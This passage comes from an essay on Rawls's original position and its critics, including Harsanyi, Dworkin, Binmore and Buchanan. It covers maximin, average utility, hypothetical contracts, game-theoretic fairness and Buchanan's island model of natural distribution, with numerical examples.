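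Rawls therefore never recommended maximin as a general rule, and in the *Restatement* he agreed with his critics that using it as one would be irrational. He thought it reasonable under three conditions, which he took from the economist William Fellner: the chooser has no reliable way to estimate how likely each circumstance is, cares little about gains above the amount that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible results of the other options.

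All three conditions apply to a woman who needs $500 by tomorrow to keep her home, has no savings, and has no idea which circumstance holds. An extra $900 would be pleasant, but losing $800 would be a disaster, so decision 3 is plainly sensible for her. None of the conditions applies to a bank that faces the same choice a thousand times a day. It would soon learn how often each circumstance comes up, could easily absorb a loss of $800, and would want the extra money.

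Rawls argues that the parties are more like the woman. They cannot estimate how likely they are to live in a tolerant society or a repressive one, because that depends on the culture and traditions of a country they know nothing about. The two principles guarantee them the basic liberties and a reasonable income, which he thinks is enough that they have little reason to gamble for more. Under the principle of average utility, a society might restrict the religion of a small and weak minority because the majority gained from it.

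The claim that the parties care little about gains above the minimum is the weakest of the three, because they are also supposed to want as many primary goods as they can get. The claim that other choices could have intolerable results is strong where religious freedom is at stake and weak where the only loss is some income. Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities a minor role in the *Restatement*, where he called maximin a useful rule of thumb that the parties could do without.

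### Harsanyi's equal chances

The economist John Harsanyi published a similar thought experiment in 1953, four years before Rawls's first version, as Daskal notes in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* (2015). Harsanyi concluded that people who did not know their own positions would choose to maximize average utility.

Rawls sets out this reasoning in steps, following the economist William Vickrey. A newcomer can join any of several societies that have the same resources but different tax policies. If she knows her abilities, she can work out where she would do best without using probabilities. If she is unsure what job her talents will get her, she can estimate her chance of getting each position and weigh the positions accordingly. If she knows nothing about herself, she may assume that she is equally likely to be anyone. In a society of n people, her chance of being any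 particular person is then 1/n, so her expected well-being equals the average, and she joins the society where the average is highest.

In a 1975 article attacking maximin, Harsanyi imagined someone in New York with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but to take it she must fly there, with a small chance that the plane will crash. The worst result of staying is a dull job and the worst result of flying is death, so under maximin she should stay, however safe the plane is. Harsanyi thought a rational person would instead consider how likely a crash is. If she values the dull job at 10, the good one at 100 and death at minus 10,000, she should fly as long as the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 112.

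Rawls could accept all this. The traveller can look up how often planes crash, and she cares a great deal about the difference between the jobs, so two of his conditions for using maximin fail. The example refutes maximin as a rule for everyday life, but Rawls did not defend it as one. The real disagreement is about whether the parties may assume equal chances.

Rawls says the parties have no grounds for the figure 1/n. The figure comes from the principle of insufficient reason, under which people who know nothing about several possibilities treat them as equally likely. The mathematician Laplace reasoned this way about two urns with different mixtures of black and red balls. If nobody knows which urn is in front of them, each has a chance of one half. Rawls thought the principle too weak a basis for a decision that will also bind the parties' descendants, when a safe alternative is available.

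Rawls's objection depends on how much his veil hides. Harsanyi's chooser knows everything about the people in a society except which of them he is. If a third of them are poor, his one-in-three chance of being poor is based on a known fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a thin veil and Rawls's a thick one. It defends the thick veil with the example of a racially segregated society, where many people have prejudiced preferences that segregation itself has encouraged. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to everyone's preferences would count these too. Harsanyi later excluded malice, envy, resentment and the pleasures of cruelty from the calculation, and Rawls asked what utilitarian reason Harsanyi could have for leaving out some satisfactions.

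Keeping out prejudice does not require hiding how many people are poor. Rawls's better reason for hiding it is that the parties are choosing principles for any society, and the number of poor people varies between societies. A critic may still suspect that he hid the number because Harsanyi's argument would succeed if the parties knew it.

Rawls also doubted that the newcomer's calculation makes sense. She might turn out to be a monk who lives for prayer or a trader who lives for profit. She values the monk's life by the monk's aims and the trader's life by the trader's, then adds the two as if they were prospects for a single person. But anyone with firm commitments would judge both lives partly by those commitments. Rawls says the calculation suits only "bare-persons", who have no aims of their own and will adopt anybody's. This is a serious objection to averaging satisfaction, but it has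 less force against averaging incomes, which Rawls himself uses to compare people.

Defenders of average utility have also looked for a factual basis for equal chances. The economist Francis Edgeworth argued that if a government maximizes utility on each of many occasions, every person will probably do best in the long run, because gains and losses will even out. Buchanan and Tullock argued similarly that people choosing a constitution cannot foresee which rules will favour them. Rawls answered with the example of a country that removes its old tariffs on imported food to lower the cost of living for workers in new industries. This may permanently weaken landowners relative to industry, and later decisions need not make up for it. Since people's starting positions affect their whole lives, he thought it unrealistic to assume that the effects would average out.

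### How much caution redistribution needs

A person can want redistribution without being as cautious as maximin requires. Niskanen's chooser, for example, values money by its square root. The square roots of his two possible incomes, $12,000 and $48,000, are about 110 and 219, which average about 164. Squaring that gives about $27,000, the value he places on the gamble. A scheme that leaves him at least that much can tax the lucky person $18,000 to $21,000 and pay the unlucky one $15,000 to $18,000. If the transfer wastes no money, both end up with $30,000, so ordinary caution is enough to produce complete equality in this case.

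The philosopher Lara Buchak's view falls between this chooser's and maximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes her principle as giving extra weight to the worst-off position without maximizing it. In her theory of risk, a person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that may be smaller than its probability. If the weight is the probability squared, a one-half chance of the better income counts for only a quarter. Niskanen's lottery is then worth 110 plus a quarter of the difference of roughly 110 between the two square roots, or about 137, the same as a guaranteed income of $18,750.

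| How the person values the lottery | Certain income worth the same | Most they would pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| By average income | $30,000 | $0 |
| By the square root of income | $27,000 | $3,000 |
| By the square root, with Buchak's extra weight on the worst outcome | $18,750 | $11,250 |
| By maximin | $12,000 | $18,000 |

None of the four would object to sharing the income equally, and all but the first would prefer it. The money in this lottery does not depend on anyone's work, so sharing it leaves the total unchanged. Utilitarians and Rawls begin to disagree when transfers reduce the total.

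Niskanen's second example takes into account that people work less when taxes are higher. A person has an equal chance of being able to earn $6, $12, $18 or $24 an hour. Under the scheme that maximizes expected utility, the least skilled person earns $8,347 a year and receives $6,095, while the most skilled earns $59,584 and pays $4,844. The tax on an extra dollar falls from 33.3 percent for the lowest earner to 9.4 percent for the highest, which encourages the most productive people to work more. Someone who followed maximin, and so cared only about the worst position, would raise taxes on the others much further, until the state could collect no more for the least skilled.

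Two of the invented economies in the previous section show how much caution is needed to reach Rawls's result. In economy B the three equal groups receive 12, 20 and 40, and in economy C they receive 11, 30 and 90. The difference principle favours B. A chooser who has an equal chance of being in each group and values money by its square root prefers C by a wide margin. She would still prefer C if each doubling of her income cut the value of an extra dollar to her by seven-eighths, but she would prefer B if it cut that value by fifteen-sixteenths. Few people are so cautious about ordinary differences in income, but someone choosing for their whole life, and their children's, might be.

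In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggested that once people understood the dangers of the original position, average utility might recommend nearly the same policies as the difference principle, which would then be preferable because it is simpler. Thirty years later, in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*, he wrote that basing the difference principle on a great aversion to uncertainty would be a very weak argument. It would also conflict with the veil of ignorance, since the parties do not know how they feel about risk.

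Economists continued to read Rawls as relying on risk aversion. In the *Restatement*, he discusses a 1981 paper in which Howe and Roemer model the original position as a game. After the veil lifts, any group may leave and hold a new lottery for income. If people care only about average income, everyone who drew less than the average will want to draw again, so no agreement lasts. Howe and Roemer concluded that the difference principle would survive only among people who were extremely averse to risk. Rawls replied that nobody wants a new draw when the rules already protect their most important interests. This is convincing for liberties, but a poor person whose liberties are secure may still want another chance at a higher income.

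### The first comparison: basic liberties

In the *Restatement*, Rawls eventually separated the two questions by having the parties make two comparisons. They first compare the two principles, taken together, with average utility on its own. They then compare the two principles with what he calls restricted utility, which keeps the equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity but replaces the difference principle with average utility above a guaranteed minimum income.

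The first comparison is mainly about liberty. Suppose a society would be happier on average if it banned the religion of one person in fifty. A party cannot tell whether the citizen they represent follows the majority religion or the banned one. Rawls thinks a party who gambled on the majority religion, hoping to give it an even better position, would not understand what religious belief is. He says that believers do not regard such convictions as negotiable.

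Daskal argues that this dispute centres on an assumption decision theorists call continuity. It says that if a person prefers a good outcome to a middling one, and the middling one to a terrible one, then the person will accept some small enough risk of the terrible outcome for the sake of the good one. Harsanyi's traveller, for example, accepts a tiny risk of death for a better job. If continuity holds for everything, there must also be some tiny risk of religious persecution worth taking for a higher income. Daskal thinks the most natural reply for a follower of Rawls is to reject continuity and say that no gain in income, however likely, can make up for any risk to the basic liberties.

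It is hard to find a loss for which this is true. Daskal points out that people take painkillers for a headache despite a tiny risk to the projects that matter most to them. He also notes that the philosopher Mathias Risse found continuity doubtful only when the choice was between earthly goods and eternal salvation or damnation. That exception matters here because many believers think salvation is at stake in religious freedom. Daskal allows that Rawls may be able to defend part of the liberty principle this way, but not the difference principle. The poorest group gets 12 or 11 in economies B and C, and nobody would think that no gain could make up for that difference.

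Rawls could also say that accepting a risk differs from agreeing to a rule. A believer who holidays in an intolerant country accepts a small chance of arrest, but she does not promise to regard the arrest as just. The parties to an agreement have to promise to live by it even if things turn out badly for them. This seems to me a better defence of equal liberty than rejecting continuity, because it does not require anyone to refuse very small risks.

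Rawls also argues that settling some matters permanently has benefits, and he illustrates this with a doughnut chain. The company could negotiate separately with each shop and demand a bigger share whenever a shop did well. Or it could set one percentage for all its shops in advance, along with minimum standards of quality. The fixed percentage may bring in less money from the best shops, but the owners know that success will not lead to new demands, so they have a reason to build up the business. Rawls thinks that fixing the basic liberties once and for all creates similar trust between citizens. The example supports settling rules early and keeping them, but it gives less support to the veil of ignorance, since a shop owner who knows that his shop is on a busy street can still benefit from a fixed percentage.

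### The second comparison: incomes above a guaranteed minimum

Rawls does not use maximin in the second comparison. Both options protect the liberties, and the minimum income rules out the worst poverty, so neither could end in an intolerable result. He sets probabilities aside and asks whether both the better off and the worse off could endorse each principle. If the guaranteed minimum is 11, for example, restricted utility permits economy C and will select it over economy B unless extra money loses its value very quickly. The difference principle selects B.

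Part of his case concerns publicity, the requirement that citizens know which principles govern their society. People who grow up under a public principle learn from it how their society regards them. In C, the poorest third would know that they had 11 rather than 12 because the change gave others more than it took from them. Rawls also thinks that the difficulty of comparing people's satisfaction would cause disputes and mistrust over whether a policy maximized average utility. A utilitarian could reduce this problem by measuring incomes instead and assuming a standard rate at which the benefit of extra money declines as income rises.

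Reciprocity is more important to Rawls's argument. Citizens who regard one another as equals will take equal shares as their starting point. Rawls then requires that at no point should the better off gain at the expense of the worse off. The move from 10 each to B meets this condition, but the move from B to C does not. He admits that there might be other conditions of reciprocity, but says it is hard to imagine what they would be.

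Everyone in C has more than the equal share of 10. A citizen who thought reciprocity meant only that everyone benefits compared with equality would therefore have no complaint about C. Rawls needs the stricter condition, and he supports it with his view that nobody deserves their talents or starting place in society. A person who doubts that the talented owe anything for their talent will probably find the looser condition sufficient.

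Rawls also argues that the difference principle would be more stable, meaning that people who grew up under it would be more likely to keep supporting it. Whichever principle a society adopts, some group could gain by renegotiating. Under the difference principle, that group is the better off, who would prefer C. Rawls hopes they will hold back because they see that the arrangement has already let them profit from their good fortune, and because they value the trust that comes from not constantly pressing their advantage. The poorest would have to sacrifice more under restricted utility, accepting less over their whole lives so that richer people can have more. Their support would depend on sympathy with others' gains, which Rawls considers a weaker motive than the wish to return benefits. He presents this as common sense, not as an experimental result.

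In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls suggested that utilitarians who tried to decide how high a minimum income should be would end up using the difference principle without noticing. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied that a society could instead set the minimum at whatever people need for a decent human life, and Rawls accepted that he had been mistaken. He then argued that such a minimum would stop the poorest from rebelling but might not stop them from withdrawing from public life, because they would feel that the society was not theirs. He conceded that the two standards might lead to similar payments in practice.

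Rawls called the first comparison quite conclusive and the second less so. He acknowledged that the difference principle had little public support. In the 1990 preface to the revised *Theory*, he wrote that the case for it was unlikely ever to be as strong as the case for equal liberties and fair opportunity. This is a fair assessment. People who do not know their positions have good reason to insist on equal liberties and to want some redistribution. Their reason to prefer B to C is weaker and depends on an idea of reciprocity that they could hold just as well if they knew their positions.

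### Whether equality is already in the starting conditions

In *Justice as Something Else* (1996), Anthony de Jasay, an independent scholar, argues that initial equality between the parties is an axiom of Rawls's theory, although Rawls tries to derive it from the claim that talents and inherited advantages are morally arbitrary. People who have not yet accepted any moral rules, he says, have no reason to be impressed by that claim, so Rawls is invoking morals to generate morals. De Jasay also denies that people choosing rules of distribution must ignore a fact just because it is morally arbitrary.

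Some passages in *A Theory of Justice* support the charge. Rawls wrote that he wanted to define the original position so as to get "the desired solution". He also supposed that each traditional theory of justice would be chosen from a starting point described in some particular way. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, designed a starting point that leads to average utility.

Rawls's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, is that the original position works out the consequences of moral convictions people already hold, for example that nobody should get better terms because of their race or their parents' wealth. Rawls also checked the results against judgments about particular cases and was prepared to revise either until they agreed. He called this agreement reflective equilibrium. In the *Restatement*, he says that libertarians who reject the outcome must show what the original position itself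 leaves out or misrepresents.

De Jasay is therefore right that equality is a premise, and Rawls does not really deny it. But equality alone does not imply the difference principle. Harsanyi's choosers are just as equal as Rawls's, and they choose to maximize average utility. Most of the argument concerns the steps from equality to the difference principle, so a reader can accept equality and still reject the difference principle.

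Scholars also disagree about the purpose of the choice in the original position. In 1971 Rawls described the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice, but in the *Restatement* he withdrew this as "simply a mistake". Gaus and Thrasher (2015), in *Rational choice and the original position*, take the earlier statement at face value. On their reading, a principle is justified because it would be the rational choice under certain conditions, and the choice is more than a way of noticing that the principle is just. They add that the conditions also provide part of the justification. De Jasay could then repeat his question about the conditions and ask why anyone should accept them.

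Locke's landowner could ask the same thing. If he already thinks that owning land should not give him a larger say in government, the original position will help him see what else follows from that belief. Otherwise, it gives him no reason to set aside the fact that he owns the land.

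## A poker hand with a card missing: whether players are bound by rules they never agreed to

Two people in the middle of a poker hand find that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in. The other refuses because he knows he is going to win and wants the pot. Ronald Dworkin used this example against Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973). The first player can say that the other would certainly have agreed to this if somebody had raised the possibility of a missing card before the deal. But nobody did, and Dworkin held that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

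An actual contract gives people a reason to keep to its terms, whatever led them to sign it. If a woman agrees to sell her car for £2,000 and then realises that she has misjudged how much she needs it, her signature is still a strong reason to hold her to the sale. The poker player never agreed to throw in the hand. Dworkin thinks the other player's point is that throwing it in is so plainly fair and sensible that only someone about to win would object. Talk of an imaginary agreement draws attention to this point but adds nothing to it. If the player about to win could show that playing on was fair, he would not also have to excuse breaking a promise, because he never made one.

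People may also have poor reasons for agreeing to something. Suppose the winner would have reluctantly accepted the rule, only because he badly wanted to play. If he had actually agreed, he would be bound by it and could not complain of duress. Since nobody asked him, he is not bound and is simply lucky.

In another of Dworkin's examples, a man who does not know what his painting is worth would sell it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court should not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Dworkin contrasts this with a doctor who gives a blood transfusion to an unconscious, bleeding man. If the man would have consented while awake, that helps to justify the transfusion, even if he later converts to another religion and condemns it. The doctor acted on what the man wanted at the time, whereas the buyer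 wants to use the painting owner's past ignorance against him.

Dworkin thinks appealing to what people would choose behind the veil of ignorance is more like the buyer's argument. He distinguishes a person's antecedent interest, which depends on what they know when they choose, from their actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Betting on the horse with the best odds is in a person's antecedent interest even if the horse loses. Behind the veil, the two principles may be everybody's best bet, but when people learn who they are, some will find they would have done better under the principle of average utility. Someone with a ticket on a longshot might gladly have sold it before the race for twice what he paid, but that doesn't entitle anyone to take it from him at that price when the horse is about to win.

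The short deck is a problem for both sides of the argument about when to set the rules. The winner's refusal shows how hard it is to agree on a fair rule after the deal. But if Dworkin is right, the other player can't settle the matter by pointing to what both players would have agreed to before the deal.

### What an imaginary agreement can show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Rawls meant the original position to draw out convictions people already hold, not to create new obligations. Suppose the winning player had insisted a week earlier on throwing in a hand because the deck held two queens of hearts. Asking him what he would have agreed to before today's deal reminds him that he thinks a faulty deck spoils a hand. His own view of the game gives him a reason to stop playing, whether or not he consents now.

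Dworkin considered the defence that the veil only keeps people from proposing rigged rules, so it does not matter that the parties know less than real people, because nobody should use the missing knowledge anyway. He answered that the veil also changes what it is prudent to choose. A gifted surgeon who knows her talent may prefer average utility, but Rawls expects her to be more cautious behind the veil. If average utility is as obviously unfair as a law that favours one named person, people can reject it without imagining a contract. If it is not obviously unfair, the veil excludes more than unfair proposals.

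This is a good objection to anyone who says that the parties' choice shows what is in the surgeon's interest. It is less damaging to the reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia, because a principle can be unfair without being obviously unfair. One way to test whether a principle is fair is to ask whether people would still support it if they did not know they would gain from it.

Like many readers, Dworkin still found the original position a natural way to think about justice, and he looked for the conviction that would explain its appeal. A contract gives every party a veto, which makes sense if people have rights, meaning that they may protect certain interests even when overriding them would serve a general goal. A veto makes little sense if the basic aim of politics is some overall goal, such as the highest average welfare, because the goal already determines the right distribution and a single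 objector could block it. It also doesn't fit a theory that starts from duties, such as obeying the Ten Commandments, since people do not discover their duties by asking what suits them.

Dworkin concluded that Rawls's theory depends on a right to equal concern and respect in the way a society designs and runs its political institutions. He did not think it depended on a right to liberty, although Rawls puts the liberty principle first. The parties choose the basic liberties to protect other things they value, and they can't be sure that fewer restrictions in general would help them, because some of their interests may depend on restricting what others do. But they cannot avoid protecting equality, since none of them can get better terms by being different from the rest. They do not choose the right to equal concern and respect, because people must already have it to take part in the choice.

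If Dworkin is correct, the winning player should throw in his hand, even though he never promised to, because his opponent's stake matters as much as his own. The right to equal concern is very abstract. One person may think that hiring on merit satisfies it, another that everyone must have the same income, and a third that a government should maximize average welfare, counting each person equally. Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being anyone, also seems to show equal concern for all. The right therefore gives people a reason to use some veil of ignorance, but they still have to decide how much it should hide. Dworkin did not defend Rawls's steps from equal concern to the two principles, and he later built his own theory of equality around an imaginary auction.

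### Keeping a promise after seeing one's cards

Even people who have actually made an agreement may not keep it once they know their positions. Rawls called this problem the "strains of commitment". The parties choose for life and cannot reconsider, so they have to choose terms they will be able to keep. Rawls says they must be able to honour the agreement "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case" (quoted in Waldron, 2015, *The strains of commitment*).

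Suppose a society could raise its average welfare by forcing one person in twenty to work unpaid in a mine. Someone behind a thin veil, who knew these odds, might like them. But if she also knows that she would run away or rebel if sent to the mine, she cannot agree in good faith. This argument doesn't require her to be especially cautious or to ignore probabilities, because it concerns what she could do afterwards. According to Waldron, some readers consider it the key to Rawls's case against utilitarianism. It is much weaker against small losses. The poorest group in economy C, with 11 instead of 12, might resent the arrangement, but they could keep to it.

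Rawls also held that people have a natural duty to comply with just institutions, whether or not they have promised to. This partly answers Dworkin, since citizens' duty to obey then rests on the justice of the rules and not on an imaginary contract. This argument does not show that they will obey.

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, the British economist and game theorist Ken Binmore (2007) thinks Rawls should have taken the strains of commitment much further. In his view, Rawls invented natural duty and Harsanyi invented "moral commitment" to hold people to the imagined deal, and nobody is entitled to invent anything of the kind. Binmore had written earlier, in *Social Contract II* (1988), that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one.

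Binmore's evidence comes partly from the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. In his version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does. According to Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, nearly all laboratory subjects end up cheating after playing for money about ten times. If they had an inner duty to keep agreements, it should have stopped them.

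People who expect to keep meeting can cooperate without police. If a player's partner responds to cheating by never cooperating again, the cheat gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round. Diamond traders in Antwerp hand over stones without written contracts because any suspicion of misconduct would shut a trader out of the market. The poker player might throw in his hand for the same reason if he plays with the same friends every week. Game theorists showed in the 1950s that repeated dealings can sustain any outcome that leaves everyone better off than if the others turned against them, a result they call the folk theorem. There are usually many such outcomes, and Binmore believes that fairness evolved as a way for people to settle on one of them.

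### Adam and Eve choose a meeting place

Binmore hypothesizes that people judge what is fair by unconsciously working out what they would agree to if somebody were going to reassign their identities at random afterwards. Ślepowroński, in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, reproduces a numerical example from Binmore's book *Natural Justice* (2005). Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places, which they value differently. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The table gives each person's gain over these amounts from meeting at five of the places. The other five have lower average gains.

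| Meeting place | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 28 | 23 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 26 |
| 9 | 40 | 6 | 23 |

Suppose that a unit of gain is worth the same to Adam as to Eve. Behind the veil, they will then compare the places by average gain, as Harsanyi's chooser would. If an outside power will enforce whatever they agree on, they choose place 8, the utilitarian answer, where the average is 26. When Eve finds out that she is Eve, she gains only 16, and the outside power makes her accept it.

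Suppose nobody can enforce the agreement, and either person may go back behind the veil at any time for a new draw. Eve has 16 at place 8. A new draw would give her an equal chance of 36 or 16, worth 26 on average, so she asks for one. If she then drew Adam's position, the other person would have 16 and ask for another draw. Place 7 has the same problem, because the person with 20 would prefer a draw worth 25. At place 5, whoever has Adam's position would ask, because it is the worse one. Place 6 is the only place where neither person has a reason to ask, since each has 24 and a new draw is also worth 24.

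The difference principle, if applied to gains, would also select place 6, because the smaller gain is largest there. Binmore thinks this supports Rawls's conclusion but not his argument for it. In Binmore's view, Rawls avoided utilitarianism only by rejecting the ordinary theory of rational choice, and could have kept that theory by dropping the assumption that people are committed to the deal.

The difference principle does not always favor equal gains, however. Suppose the only possible arrangements are one that gives two people 10 each and one that gives them 12 and 40. Rawls would choose the second. Yet whoever had 12 would prefer a new draw, worth 26 on average, so only the equal arrangement would survive repeated draws. The person with 12 might foresee this and not ask for a new draw, since repeated draws would leave them with only 10. Eve has no such reason to avoid a new draw at place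 8, because a series of draws ending at place 6 would raise her gain from 16 to 24. If people look ahead in this way, the argument supports Rawls's principle better than it supports equality.

### Whether the loser can get a new draw

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that Eve can get a new draw. Place 8 needs no enforcement once Eve expects Adam to be there, because she gains 16 by going and nothing by going anywhere else. The lack of enforcement would therefore upset place 8 only if she could also reopen the choice. Like the poker player with the winning hand, Adam, who gains 36, has no selfish reason to let her.

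Eve could threaten to stay at home, but Adam could do the same, and they would then be bargaining face to face. The standard prediction, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is that two equally powerful bargainers will settle on the outcome with the largest product of their gains. Here that is place 7, where 30 times 20 makes 600, compared with 576 at places 6 and 8. Self-interest without the veil thus leads to neither the utilitarian nor the egalitarian result.

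Binmore answers that people go back behind the veil by habit, and that the habit evolved. Hunters who agree to share food insure one another against bad luck, and none of them knows when agreeing whether he will be lucky tomorrow. Vampire bats also share food. They die if they go several nights without blood, and they are more likely to feed a roostmate that has fed them before. Binmore suggests that people first shared this way within families, then mistakenly treated some strangers as relatives, and kept the habit where it worked.

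This is a plausible account of sharing when luck comes and goes. The next hunt is a new draw, so a lucky hunter has a selfish reason to share. But Eve will never become Adam, and a landowner will not become one of his own tenants. Someone whose advantage is permanent gains nothing by pretending he might lose it, except the goodwill of people he needs. The redraw argument is therefore weakest for natural endowments and inherited wealth, the inequalities that concerned Rawls most.

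It also assumes that a new draw takes no time or trouble. If the time and trouble of each draw reduced Eve's payoff by 5, place 7 would also survive, because her 20 would equal the draw's 25 minus 5. If they reduced it by 10, place 8 would survive too.

The economist Robert Sugden, commenting on Binmore's lecture, doubted that people imagine any such bargain. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, the one who arrives first usually goes first. Each driver follows this convention because he expects others to, and he thinks anyone who breaks it is unfair. Sugden's explanation requires neither a veil nor a comparison of the drivers' gains. Binmore replied that Rawls and Harsanyi had independently noticed something real about human fairness, but admitted that his own method was speculative.

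### What Binmore's version leaves out

Rawls connected the original position with Immanuel Kant's idea that moral principles are ones a person could will everybody to follow. Binmore calls this connection "window-dressing". He thinks people find the original position attractive because they recognise in it the norms they already use to decide who gets a parking space or whose turn it is to wash up. He claims no moral authority for his own view either, so he can predict that Adam and Eve will settle on place 6, but he can't tell Adam that he would wrong Eve by refusing. Eve could make that complaint if she had the right to equal concern that Dworkin describes.

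Binmore also says that the human sense of fairness did not evolve for use on the scale of a nation state. He would still like reformers to use the original position for large questions, provided they use it as people do for small ones. Ślepowroński finds this hard to reconcile with Binmore's warnings against generalising from small, close-knit groups, and complains that Binmore never says which policies would follow. He adds that large societies also coordinate through markets and hierarchies, which Binmore hardly compares with fairness. Binmore's account leaves out the basic liberties and primary goods, which Rawls meant to use to judge constitutions.

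So far, a unit of gain has counted equally for both people, but Binmore thinks each society has its own customary rate for comparing one person's gains with another's. He gives each person a number, and an outcome is fair when each person's gain, divided by his or her number, is the same. If Adam's number is 3 and Eve's is 2, the fair meeting place is 7, because 30 divided by 3 and 20 divided by 2 are both 10. Binmore argues that custom will gradually change these numbers until the fair outcome is the one people would have reached by bargaining without any idea of fairness, which in this example is also place 7. Eve would eventually get what she could have got by bargaining, and she would think it fair. Fairness could still make a difference for a time after circumstances changed, while people went on using the old numbers.

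The initial distribution also affects the result, because Binmore counts gains from whatever people have without an agreement. Suppose the two numbers are equal again, but Adam has other friends to see, so he gets 14 instead of 4 if he does not meet Eve. His gain falls by 10 at every place. Their gains are now equal at place 7, where both gain 20. Eve ends up with 22 instead of the 26 she would have had at place 6, only because Adam needs the meeting less. Binmore described his ideas as closely related to those of Buchanan, who also starts from what people already hold and expects them to renegotiate when it changes. For Rawls, Adam's extra friends would give him a threat advantage, which the veil of ignorance is meant to remove.

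## Two people on an island: Buchanan's argument that distribution comes first

In Binmore's theory, which deals are fair depends on what each person would have without a deal. James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on politics and constitutions, had already asked how people come to hold what they have when no law protects it. His answer, in the chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) available on Econlib, is the fullest case for the claim that distribution comes first.

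Buchanan begins with two men, A and B, each alone on his own island. They differ in their wants, their abilities and what their islands provide, so a man of mediocre talent may live better than a gifted one. Neither needs any law. Buchanan wants to explain ownership, so he does not say that they own anything.

He then puts both men on one island. Food is scarcer for each because the other is gathering it too, and each has to spend time hiding and guarding his stores. But each can now also steal food, and the man who is better at farming may not be better at stealing.

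At first nobody steals. A puts in six units of effort and gets ten bananas, and B puts in five units and gets twelve. Buchanan calls this starting point arbitrary. It cannot last, because either man will do better by raiding the other's stores if he expects them to be unguarded. The two keep adjusting until neither can gain by changing how much effort he gives to farming, guarding and raiding. Buchanan calls what each man then holds the natural distribution, a term he took from the economist Winston Bush.

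Buchanan gives no figures for this outcome, but an invented case can illustrate it. Suppose each man has 12 units of effort a day. Each unit he spends on farming grows one banana, and he spends the rest fighting over the combined crop. The men divide the crop in proportion to how hard they fight. A is stronger, so one unit of his fighting counts as much as four of B's.

| | A's fighting | B's fighting | Bananas grown | A gets | B gets |
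|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fights, and each keeps what he grows | 0 | 0 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Natural distribution | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Both halve their fighting | 2 | 4 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

At the natural distribution, A would get slightly less than 8 if he fought with 3 or 5 units of effort, and B cannot gain by changing his effort either. B fights harder than A because he keeps only a third of any extra banana he grows.

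Buchanan holds that the men have no basis for a contract before they reach this point. In a contract each side gives something up, and until the struggle settles, neither man knows what he would have if he refused. A might insist that he could take the whole crop, and B that he could defend half of it. Once the struggle settles, both know that A will reject any deal that gives him less than 8 and B any deal that gives him less than 4. Something like property has then come out of the struggle without any agreement.

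The argument shows only that the two people need a shared estimate of how each would do without a deal, and they might reach that estimate without fighting. Buchanan allows that the natural distribution may never occur and would still influence the terms. So his "after", like Rawls's "before", concerns what people know when they choose, and the people on the island know what each of them could hold by force.

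### Disarmament, property and slavery

Both men waste effort on fighting, so each has a reason to fight less if the other will. If both halve their fighting, A gets 12 and B gets 6. Neither would do this alone, because if A cut his fighting to 2 while B stayed at 8, A would get only 7. Buchanan calls such a pact disarmament. He sees it as the beginning of law because both men now accept limits on what they may do, although neither has yet admitted that the other has a right to his bananas.

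They might also agree at the start that each will leave the other's crop alone. Each would then have 12, which is better for both than fighting. Buchanan thinks people could well settle on this rule because it is simple and everyone can see it. It is also close to Locke's view that people own what they produce by their labour. But Buchanan gives the rule no special standing, because any division of the 24 bananas that gave A more than 8 and B more than 4 would also be better for both than fighting, and A might hold out for 16.

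Sometimes one man would do worse under Locke's rule than by stealing. Suppose A has good land and can grow 20 bananas, while B can grow only 4 with the same work. Without law, B steals from A and ends up with 7, leaving A with 13. B will not give up stealing to live on 4. But if A hands over 5 bananas each season, A has 15 and B has 9, so both have more than they did when B stole. Buchanan concludes that some redistribution may have to come before anyone can have secure property. B gets the 5 bananas because he is able to steal, so a man too weak to steal would have no claim to them. Buchanan notes that a payment can also be needed when one man has scruples about stealing and the other has none.

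The payment could also come later. Someone who had little to gain from disarmament might join if the contract funded public services through progressive income taxes. Buchanan thought that under such a constitution poor people, as fellow members of the community, could claim part of the income of the rich, though not on the basis of some higher ethical principle.

He also accepts that great inequality can lead to something like slavery. If A's fighting counted a hundred times as much as B's, the natural distribution would give A about 10.9 bananas and B about 1.1. Both would gain from a contract under which B farmed all day, kept 2 bananas and gave A the other 10, leaving A with 22. Buchanan describes this kind of contract, in which the weak work for the strong in return for more than bare subsistence. He admits this is a "somewhat tortuous interpretation" of slavery, and says he includes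 it to make his theory fully general.

Any of these contracts is subject to the Prisoners' Dilemma. Two people can deter each other by threatening to retaliate, but in a large community one person's theft hardly changes how everyone else behaves, so the members need an enforcer. Buchanan compares the state to a referee for two boys who have agreed how to divide some marbles and want to play a game. The referee stops them cheating but does not choose the rules or hand out the marbles. Buchanan thinks people who say the state defines property rights confuse enforcing those rights with defining them.

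The comparison does not explain who will control the referee. Buchanan's co-author Brennan raised this problem after Buchanan's death in 2013, writing in *James Buchanan and the Economics of Anarchy* that Buchanan seemed to have a blind spot about why self-interested people who know their positions would enforce or obey rules they had agreed to earlier.

### From the card table to the island

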